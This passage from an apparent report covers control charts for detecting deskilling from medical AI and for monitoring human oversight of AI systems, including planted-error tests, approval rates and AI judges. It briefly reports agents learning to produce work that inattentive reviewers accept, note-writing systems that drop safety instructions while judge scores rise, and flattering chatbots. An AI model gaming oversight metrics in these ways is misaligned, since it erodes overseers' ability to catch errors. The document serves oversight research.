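AI can also improve unaided work. Tsipursky describes a study of 5,172 customer-support agents who resolved 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant and kept some of that gain when the assistant was down. Unaided skill could therefore rise or fall, so a two-sided chart makes sense.

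### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best evidence on loss of skill among experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

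*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which the date determined whether a colonoscopy used it. Among colonoscopies done without AI, the proportion that detected at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

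After AI was introduced, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it. Anyone comparing only these two rates would conclude that AI added 2.9 points, although detection was lower than before its introduction, even with AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points on average. A tool that effective would have raised the 22.4% rate to 30.5%, hiding the loss completely because routine figures would have shown an improvement of two points over the rate before AI.

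The main objection to this before-and-after comparison is that it had no group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have inspected less carefully, but the study has no data on how long each inspection took.

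Differences in recorded patient characteristics are a less likely explanation. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjustment for age, sex and the presence of alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean. But nobody chose the four centres for having an unusually good three months, so regression to the mean explains the differences between centres better than it explains the overall fall.

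It is also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or just paid less attention. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI made the doctors less motivated and focused without it. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their effort from spotting growths to other parts of the examination. They argue that this is harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when AI is absent or wrong. A chart would look the same whether doctors lost skill or attention, but the remedies may differ. In reply to their critics, Budzyń and colleagues described the study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result.

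Later research has not confirmed the decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

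| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | – |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases. However, the confidence intervals do not rule out a true fall of about 5 points in either group, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The two studies also measured different situations, since the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once AI is gone, which would fit a lapse of attention better than forgetting.

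A Japanese study used CUSUM analysis and found no decline either. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a hospital that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023, and matched 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without it. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the same study, reports that the CUSUM covered only colonoscopies without AI, in blocks of 50. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% before AI was introduced did better than the acceptable limit. The others stayed between the acceptable and unacceptable limits. Regression to the mean would have pulled the first group down, so it can't explain their good results.

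These charts show little about individual doctors. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53, so each performed an average of about 44 unaided colonoscopies over three years. The group's results could easily have hidden a decline in a few of them. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial on the study, adds that it covered one hospital and no beginners, and that the team included developers of the AI system.

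The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI only in the Polish colonoscopy study. With so little evidence, it is uncertain whether colonoscopy AI erodes skill, so a hospital has good reason to measure its doctors' skill.

### A CUSUM for unaided detection

The Polish figures can show how quickly a chart would detect such a fall. The following is a calculation, not a result from the study. It takes 28.4% as the baseline and 22.4% as the rate to detect, and gives each unaided colonoscopy a log-likelihood weight:

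- adenoma found: log(0.224/0.284) = −0.237
- no adenoma found: log(0.776/0.716) = +0.080

The average change in the total per colonoscopy is:

- before the fall: 0.284 × (−0.2373) + 0.716 × 0.0805 = −0.0098
- after the fall: 0.224 × (−0.2373) + 0.776 × 0.0805 = +0.0093

With weights of this kind, and ignoring the overshoot, Siegmund's approximation becomes:

time between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1)/0.0098

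mean delay ≈ (e⁻ʰ + h − 1)/0.0093

A limit of h = 4 gives one false alarm in about 5,000 colonoscopies and a mean detection delay of about 325 colonoscopies. Allowing for overshoot raises these figures to roughly 5,800 and 340.

The table converts the delay to months using the rate of unaided colonoscopies in the second Polish period, when 19 doctors at four centres performed 648 in about three months. The last column gives the delay for a fall half as large, to 25.4%, which takes about 860 colonoscopies to detect.

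| Chart covers | Unaided colonoscopies a month | Time between false alarms | Delay, 6-point fall | Delay, 3-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 11 | 37 years | 29 months | 6 years |
| One centre | 54 | 8 years | 6 months | 16 months |
| All four centres | 216 | 2 years | 1.5 months | 4 months |

A chart for one doctor is too slow to be of much use, even if the doctor's detection rate falls by a fifth. Pooling data from several doctors makes the chart fast enough to allow a higher limit. With h = 6, the chart for all four centres would give a false alarm about once every 16 years instead of once every two years, while the mean delay in detecting a 6-point fall would grow only from 1.5 months to 2.5.

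However, a pooled chart can't show which doctor's rate has fallen. If one doctor's rate fell by 6 points and the other 18 stayed the same, the pooled rate would fall by just 0.3 points.

These delays also assume a known baseline. A baseline rate estimated from 795 colonoscopies has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the true rate had been 26.8%, the chart would give a false alarm about once every 1,700 colonoscopies instead of every 5,000. A hospital should therefore collect plenty of unaided data before it adopts AI.

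### Designing AI-free trials

The Polish centres had many unaided colonoscopies because a research trial switched the AI off on some days. A hospital that uses AI for every patient has no unaided procedures, so it has to create them. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and scheduling regular periods of work or simulation with the AI off. To provide data for a control chart, these periods have to serve as *AI-free trials*, in which people do comparable tasks without help at regular intervals.

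If the four Polish centres had switched off AI for a tenth of their 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, they would have had 46 unaided colonoscopies a month, and a control chart would have taken seven months on average to detect a 6-point fall. A single doctor who did a tenth of their colonoscopies without AI would have had two or three unaided colonoscopies a month, and the chart would have taken about eleven years on average to detect the same fall.

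Tasks should stay equally difficult over time. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell by 10 percentage points, detection would fall by about 2 points with no change in skill. Risk adjustment can correct for differences in the data, such as age. Testing doctors on recorded examinations avoids the problem because the difficulty of the cases is known. But such a test measures only recognition, so it would miss a decline in how thoroughly a doctor moves the camera around a real bowel.

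Somebody outside the department should schedule the AI-free periods at random, because staff who know that next Tuesday will be AI-free can book easy patients for that day or practise beforehand. Even with random timing, staff will notice when the AI is off and may concentrate harder than they would during a real failure. Unplanned outages, like those in the customer-support study, come closer to real failures, although the disruption itself can affect results.

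A comparison group would have answered the main objection to the Polish study. If doctors without AI had declined as much that winter, AI would not be the cause. The analyst can chart the difference between the two groups, but a difference between two equally large groups has twice the variance of one group's result, so detection takes about twice as long. Finding people who don't use AI will also become harder as it spreads. A hospital network can delay this problem by introducing a tool in different departments at different times, in random order.

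Repeated testing creates *practice effects*. People remember test cases and get used to the format, so their scores can rise while their skill falls. Using new cases of matched difficulty reduces the effect of memory, and a comparison group that takes the same tests helps correct for both memory and familiarity with the format. Working without AI may also preserve the skill being measured. If so, the people tested benefit, but their results will overestimate the skill of colleagues who always use AI. Testing a different random sample of staff each time keeps this effect small.

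If AI improves detection, withholding it can harm patients. Based on the Polish difference of 2.9 percentage points, 325 colonoscopies without AI would miss adenomas in about nine patients that AI would have helped to find. Based on the 8.1-point difference from the meta-analysis, the number would be 26. The harm is probably smaller than these counts suggest, because many adenomas never become dangerous. In the Japanese study, the detection rate for advanced adenomas was 4.1% with AI and 4.7% without, and the difference was not significant. Budzyń and colleagues add that many observational studies have found no benefit from AI.

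Doctors who read scans could record their own judgment before seeing the AI's findings, so that their unaided skill can be measured without withholding the AI's help from patients. But Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. The first reading may therefore underestimate how well doctors would do if they knew they had no AI support. Simulation is the better choice for skills it can measure well, because no patient goes without help.

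An organisation should test only the skills that its people still need to catch the AI's errors or to carry on without it. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening it. A hospital that had charted skill in open surgery would have recorded a real decline that mattered less every year.

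### People who leave and people who never learned

The average skill of a workforce can change even if nobody's skill does. Suppose a department has ten doctors who detect adenomas in 34.4% of colonoscopies and ten who detect them in 22.4%, for an average of 28.4%. If five of the better doctors retire and their replacements have a rate of 22.4%, the average falls by 3 percentage points to 25.4%, which is half of the Polish decline. Budzyń and colleagues avoided this problem by including only doctors who worked in both periods.

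A long-running chart can compare each person with their own baseline and pool the differences. This shows whether the people who stayed have lost skill, but it misses the skill the department loses when good people leave, so the department should also publish the plain average. It should also record who skips AI-free trials, because people who have lost confidence in working without AI have the most reason to avoid them.

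Newcomers have no baseline from before AI. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper of the European Society for Organ Transplantation, uses the term "never-skilling" for the possibility that doctors rely on AI before they have developed core competencies. A chart that compares such doctors with their own first results would show steady performance even if they had always performed poorly. Improvement does not rule out that AI slowed their learning. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors reached the last phase about two years after they started, but they might have learned more in that time without AI.

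A variant called the learning-curve CUSUM suits newcomers better. It assumes that a trainee is not yet competent, and signals when there is enough evidence of competence. Verhaeghe, El Hachem and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of operator performance during oocyte retrievals*, used it for seven trainees at a French hospital who were learning to collect eggs for fertility treatment. Four reached the standard, after treating between 46 and 82 ovaries. A profession that keeps such records can check whether the number of unaided cases trainees need to reach the standard changes after AI becomes part of their training. The comparison should include trainees who never reach the standard, since leaving them out would hide the most serious failures.

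### Monitoring experienced doctors in practice

The same French study shows that charting experienced doctors is feasible. Verhaeghe and colleagues ran an ordinary CUSUM on 220 procedures performed by the five senior doctors in 2017 and 2018. A procedure counted as a success if the doctor obtained eggs from at least half of the follicles, and the standard was success in 60% of procedures. The laboratory counted the eggs as part of its normal work, so the chart needed no extra tests. The main practical problem was missing or incomplete records, which excluded 88 of the hospital's 762 procedures.

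Two of the senior doctors never crossed the limit, two crossed it once and one crossed it twice. Verhaeghe and colleagues still concluded that the senior doctors' performance remained adequate, which may be right because the limit was low. If the chart used the same 15-point margin as the trainees' charts, four failures in a row would be enough to cross it, and a doctor performing exactly at the standard would cross it about once in 40 procedures. Four crossings in 220 procedures would then be no evidence of a decline. The analysis was retrospective, so nobody had to decide how to respond to an alarm.

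No published study appears to have set a baseline and a limit before AI arrived and then plotted unaided results as they came in to detect loss of skill. The Japanese study comes closest because it collected its data prospectively, but it used the CUSUM to describe learning curves in a matched sample rather than to raise an alarm. The Polish centres already had most of what such a chart requires, including a system that switched the AI off by date and more than 200 unaided colonoscopies a month. If detection really fell by 6 points, a chart would probably have signalled within the three months after AI arrived, and the centres could have checked at the time whether their heavier workload was to blame.

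## Detecting changes in trust and in human control over AI

Human control over AI is harder to measure than a doctor's success at finding adenomas. People have control if they can notice when a system does something they don't want, and can then change or stop the system. Organisations mostly record what is easier to count, such as how often people use AI, approve its actions or say they trust it. Any of these can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

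### Proposed indicators

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) propose the broadest list of indicators, covering the economy, culture and the state, where they fear that people will gradually lose influence. Their economic metrics include labour's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring the share of widely consumed content that AI creates, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are. The political metrics include the complexity of legislation (as a sign of whether people can still understand it) and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security agencies.

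Of these, only the labour share, at about 60%, has a long data series, and it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Most of the others have no readings, schedule or baseline, and would first need to be defined. For example, someone would have to decide whether AI "made" a decision that it drafted and a board approved in five minutes. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also treats indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions as still to be developed.

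Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, gives a formula that a single organisation could use:

autonomy preservation = 1 − (automation-only decisions / all decisions)

A decision is automation-only if it goes ahead without meaningful human review or a chance to override or contest it. The organisation calculates the figure over a rolling window and acts when it falls below a fixed threshold (0.8 in a hospital triage example).

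Like other level thresholds, this one is slow to detect a gradual decline. Suppose people review 95% of an organisation's 1,000 monthly decisions, and the share starts to fall by one percentage point a month. The threshold would trigger an alarm after about 15 months, and a twelve-month rolling window would add another five or six. If the monthly figure otherwise varies only by chance, sigma is 0.7 points, and a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would signal after about three months. Basir also proposes an alarm for reliance on AI that grows too quickly, but a slow drift would not trigger it.

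The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* is meant to collect indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society. Its introduction gives no schedule for readings and no baseline. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to control charting. Its template for overseeing AI systems has staff look for clusters of clinicians' overrides every week or month, and separate random variation from drift. Developers of AI agents occasionally publish figures on how often users approve an agent's actions.

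| Indicator | What it counts | How often | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | Workers' share of national income | At least yearly | About 60% |
| Other economic, cultural and political metrics | AI's part in decisions, content and government | No schedule | None |
| Autonomy preservation | Share of decisions with meaningful human review | Rolling window | None, but a fixed threshold |
| Public dashboard | AI's influence on several parts of society | No stated schedule | None stated |
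| Clinicians' overrides | Clusters of rejected AI outputs | Weekly or monthly | Up to each organisation |
| Approvals of agents' actions | Share of requests that users accept | Occasional publications | None |

Nobody appears to have used a CUSUM or EWMA chart to track society-wide human control over AI. For most of these indicators, nobody has collected the data a chart would need.

### Adoption, empowerment and trust

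A forum post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, objects that many proposed metrics do not distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If AI writes all of a programmer's code, the programmer may have lost control of the software or may be building things they couldn't build before. A chart of AI's share of code would show the same rise in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and one of their open research questions is how to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces them.

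The post suggests several ways to add the missing information. Interviews with people who use AI in a particular job could help explain a signal, though they are too slow and varied to chart. Another option is to use formal measures of power, which calculate how well someone could achieve many different goals from their current position. The post warns against taking these measures too literally, since a remote control for the universe would give little power to someone who did not know what the buttons did.

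Predictability is easier to chart. People who understand a system should be able to predict important features of its behaviour. An organisation could ask staff each month what its AI will do in fifty new cases and plot the share they get right.

The post also mentions asking people whether they feel disempowered, but their answers may mislead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study of real conversations with the chatbot Claude. In some of them, users' beliefs, values or actions drifted away from reality, yet the users rated those conversations favourably.

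Surveys of trust have the same weakness, as well as the sampling error and shifting baselines that affect any long trust series. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which people preferred the more flattering models and trusted them more. Trust can therefore rise without any gain in reliability, and such a rise is not an improvement.

A better indicator is whether people trust AI more when it is right than when it is wrong. An organisation can show people answers it has already checked and record which ones they accept. For example, people might accept 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones at first, then 95% and 80% a year later. Trust has risen, but the gap between the two rates has halved from 30 points to 15. With 500 answers of each kind, the first gap has a sampling standard deviation of 2.6 points, so a single later reading would be enough to detect the change. A gap of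 zero would mean that people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones.

### Better AI or weaker review?

The override rate falls if the AI improves, if reviewers become complacent, or if the cases get easier. Suppose reviewers never reject a correct output. Then:

override rate = AI's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

If 10% of the AI's outputs contain errors and reviewers catch 80% of those errors, the override rate is 8%. The table shows two ways this rate could fall to 4%.

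| | Before | Better AI | Weaker review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Override rate | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Outputs with an error that gets through | 2% | 1% | 6% |

A CUSUM of the override rate would signal equally fast in both scenarios, although six times as many errors get through in one as in the other. Easier cases would look like an improvement in the AI, but this apparent improvement would disappear if harder cases returned.

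An organisation can use *planted errors* to tell whether the AI has improved or human review has weakened. It slips outputs with known errors into the reviewers' normal work and records how many they catch. For example, the catch rate would stay at 80% if the AI has improved but fall to 40% if review has weakened.

A simple CUSUM for the catch rate adds 2 points for each planted error that reviewers miss and subtracts 1 for each they catch. These are roughly the log-likelihood weights for detecting a fall from 80% to 50%, rescaled to whole numbers. On average, each planted error lowers the total by 0.4 points if the catch rate is 80%, raises it by 0.2 if the rate is 60%, and raises it by 0.8 if the rate is 40%. The next table shows how long the chart takes on average to signal if its limit is 12 points.

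| True catch rate | Planted errors until a signal | With 10 a month | With 40 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (no change) | 1,650 | 14 years | 3.4 years |
| 70% | 136 | 14 months | 3.4 months |
| 60% | 41 | 4 months | 1 month |
| 40% | 14 | 6 weeks | 11 days |

Ten planted errors a month are therefore enough to detect a collapse in review, but detecting a ten-point decline takes more than a year. The baseline needs more tests, because even after 100 planted errors the estimated catch rate has a standard error of 4 points. If the baseline were set at 80% but the true rate were 76%, the chart would give a false alarm every 490 planted errors instead of every 1,650.

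The test works only if planted errors resemble real ones and reviewers cannot tell that they were planted. Somebody must also remove any planted errors that reviewers miss before those errors do harm. A commenter on the forum post thinks such tests would probably catch many failures of oversight, but mainly the kinds that people expect and can easily turn into a test. The commenter adds that an institution can also fail after a reviewer has noticed an error, because it responds slowly or fears liability. An organisation could therefore also measure how long it takes to correct a flagged error.

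Independent audits use real errors instead. Experts check a random sample of outputs without knowing what the reviewers decided. If they check 200 outputs that reviewers accepted, they should find about four missed errors in the original situation, two if the AI has improved, and twelve or thirteen if review has weakened. Tracking the catch rate takes more work, because auditors have to check about ten outputs to find one error, or twenty if the AI's error rate is 5%. Auditors can also miss the same errors that reviewers miss. An organisation could use planted errors to measure the catch rate frequently, and an occasional audit to check that the planted errors are realistic.

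### How often users approve what AI agents do

Some of the most detailed public data on approvals concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in manual mode asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts in spring 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97% by August. So the rejection rate more than halved, from 7% to 3%, much like the override rate in the worked example.

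Two figures from separate publications are not a time series, and the prompts may have changed between them. Many users had set rules that let whole classes of commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approvals, so the approval rate excludes those sessions. If careless users switch to that mode, the remaining users could reject a larger share of prompts even as people check less of the agent's work overall.

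The August publication also describes a planted-error test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent in a test environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. They blocked the command 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code, so real users may do better, but the decline within sessions suggests that repeated prompts reduce attention.

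The test also shows that the rejection rate is a poor measure of how well users review commands. If users rejected only dangerous commands and caught 13.6% of them, a 3% rejection rate would mean that 22% of all commands were dangerous. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so many of the rejections must have other reasons. Users reject a much larger share of the plans the agent presents for approval, 39%.

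A single test provides a baseline, but the developer would need to repeat it, perhaps every month, to see a trend. The logarithmic rule suggests that a CUSUM set to give one false alarm per 10,000 planted prompts would need about 400 prompts to detect a halving of the catch rate. Each user would see at most one planted prompt, so few would learn to expect them. If sessions became longer, the average catch rate could fall even if users were as careful as before at each stage of a session, so the analyst should compare prompts shown at the same stage.

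Experience changes how people supervise the agent. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The first change suggests less control and the second suggests more, which Anthropic interprets as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing context or corrections (32%) and that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate measures how many harmful actions users let through.

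The evidence from Anthropic's staff is a little stronger. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This makes better AI a more likely explanation for the fall than weaker review, although a successful task can still have harmful side effects that nobody noticed.

A changing mix of users can also change these indicators, just as staff turnover can change a department's average skill. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and so many new users could lower the overall auto-approval rate even if no individual user became more careful.

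The published figure closest to Basir's indicator comes from the same research, in which Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through its programming interface. That is below Basir's example threshold of 0.8, but the two are hard to compare. One decision can consist of many actions, "involved in some way" is a looser standard than meaningful review, and people may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

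### When AI produces more than people can check

Review can also weaken because there is too much to read. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, use the term *oversight saturation* for when agents outpace their reviewers and scrutiny becomes superficial before any failure reveals it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also describes overloaded reviewers rubber-stamping work. Its recommendations include training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and ensuring that overriding the AI does not hurt their careers.

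Suppose a reviewer needs four minutes to check an output properly and has eight hours a day, enough for 120 outputs. If 10% of outputs contain errors and the reviewer catches 80% of them, the reviewer makes about ten overrides a day. If the volume then doubles to 240 and the reviewer checks half properly and approves the rest without checking, the catch rate falls to 40%, as in the example of weaker review. The reviewer still makes about ten overrides a day, so a chart of the number of overrides would show no change. The override rate would halve, and a manager might think the AI had improved.

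Tracking minutes of review per output would give an earlier warning without the need to plant errors, and many organisations already have the data. In this example, review time falls from four minutes to two per output as the volume doubles. Practice or better tools can also make review faster, so a signal should lead to a larger round of planted errors.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes a formality once the volume of material persistently exceeds capacity. It cites an analysis of more than two million preprints in which researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. It proposes limiting how much material enters review. Choosing what to admit is difficult, because AI may choose badly and people would use up the time the limit is meant to save.

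Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI erodes the attention and skills reviewers need for oversight, which is one reason to run unaided skill tests alongside planted errors. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, found that people check agents less critically as the agents prove useful, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. Detecting this requires monitoring how people respond to agents as well as what the agents do, but the paper states that no existing technical framework addresses people's responses.

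### Charting human control while AI use is growing

AI use is expected to grow, so it has no stable baseline. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems by early 2026. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity more than doubled within months of late 2025. A CUSUM of weekly users or of the GitHub share would signal quickly and keep rising, but it would only show growth that people already knew about.

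Changes to a product can also shift the baseline suddenly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode on 24 March in which an automated check replaces most permission prompts. The mode was available to all users by 10 July and became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. After that, the people who still saw permission prompts were increasingly those who had chosen to keep them. A later approval rate would describe a different group of users, so it could not continue the series from 93% to 97%.

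One solution is to chart departures from a plan. Suppose a benefits agency decides that AI will settle 10% of claims without human review in January and two percentage points more each month. The difference between the actual and planned shares should average zero, so the agency can chart it with an ordinary CUSUM. A signal would mean that staff were handing over more or fewer decisions than planned. The agency should not revise the plan to match the results, because the plan would then become a moving baseline.

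The agency can also chart measures that should stay steady however much AI it uses:

- the catch rate for planted errors
- the share of flagged errors that staff correct within a day
- the time staff take to stop the system in a drill

These measures more closely reflect people's ability to notice a problem and act on it. Their baselines should date from before the expansion, and the tests should cover the kinds of decision that people will still have to supervise.

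If the agency does chart the share of decisions that people review, it should chart each type of decision separately. In Anthropic's data, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If an agency had only these two kinds of task, and the complex ones grew from 20% to 50% of the total, the overall share would fall from 83% to 77% even if oversight of each kind stayed the same. The fall might still matter, because people would be supervising a smaller share of the work, but separate charts would let the agency see that the mix of tasks had caused it.

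### Clinicians' disagreement with an AI judge

Hospitals use AI to draft notes, and it produces them faster than clinicians can check them. Some hospitals therefore use a second model, an *AI judge*, to grade the drafts. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (November 2026), medical researchers Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues propose a form of human oversight in which clinicians audit some of the cases, and a risk-adjusted CUSUM or a sequential test tracks how often the clinicians disagree with the judge. The researchers have not yet tried it.

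Suppose clinicians normally disagree with the judge in 10% of audited cases, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 15%. Each disagreement adds 0.405 to the total and each agreement subtracts 0.057. With h = 4, and ignoring overshoot, the formulas used earlier for colonoscopy give one false alarm in about 4,600 audited cases and a mean delay of about 250 cases. A hospital that audits ten cases a week would wait an average of about six months for the alarm, even if the judge assesses thousands of notes in that time.

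Rising disagreement can mean that the judge, the AI writing the notes, or the mix of patients has changed. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend having the judge regularly re-score a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled. If its scores on those cases change, the judge has changed. Clinicians must also check new cases, since old ones cannot show whether the judge scores today's cases accurately.

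A judge's rate of disagreement with clinicians may hold steady even as the judge catches a smaller share of unsafe notes. In a hypothetical example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge disagrees with clinicians on 10 of 100 notes, missing five unsafe notes and wrongly flagging five safe ones. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge catches 90% of them, but if only the five it missed are unsafe, it catches none. A hospital should therefore chart missed unsafe notes separately from false alarms.

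Disagreement can also fall because clinicians defer to the judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want its verdict hidden from auditors. They cite a study of mammograms in which wrong AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy. They also want random checks of notes that the judge passed, and of cases where the judge and clinician agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

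A signal should prompt a review of the judge, its criteria, the system it grades and the mix of cases. Switching off the judge straight away could be dangerous if it is blocking unsafe notes, so the hospital needs a tested fallback.

### When an indicator becomes a target

People who know that their manager watches an indicator can change it without changing what it is supposed to measure. If the manager rewards a low override rate, reviewers can approve everything. A minimum rate can instead lead them to reject correct outputs. Suppose the manager requires overrides of at least 8%, and the AI's error rate then falls to 5%. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors would override only 4% of outputs, so to meet the minimum they would have to reject correct outputs equal to another 4% of the total. Basir's share of reviewed decisions is also easy to raise by adding an "approve" button that people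 click without reading.

AI systems can produce the same effect without anyone intending it. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a note-writing system that leaves out an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria do not cover such instructions, the note can pass. If developers then keep whichever version scores highest, the omission may become more common while the scores improve. In one study they cite, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to an AI judge, but correct diagnoses fell by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. With a judge from another model family, the measured reduction in overconfidence was only 13.1 points.

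Human approvals can also become a target in this way. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which developers train agents on the responses of overseers whose attention has already declined. The agents could then learn to produce work that tired reviewers accept, so the approval rate would rise as review got worse.

The catch rate for planted errors is harder to fake, but reviewers can still inflate it by learning to recognise the tests or by rejecting anything that looks slightly doubtful. An organisation should therefore also plant outputs that it knows to be correct and chart how often reviewers reject them. If reviewers catch more errors only because they reject more of everything, the rejection rate for correct outputs will also rise. Somebody outside the department should write the tests and keep them secret, and the results should not decide reviewers' pay. Abou Mrad and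 colleagues point out that a sealed set of test cases stops being independent once its results start guiding revisions. The organisation should therefore replace any planted errors it has used for training with new ones, and keep some of the old type in reserve to check that the difficulty has not changed.
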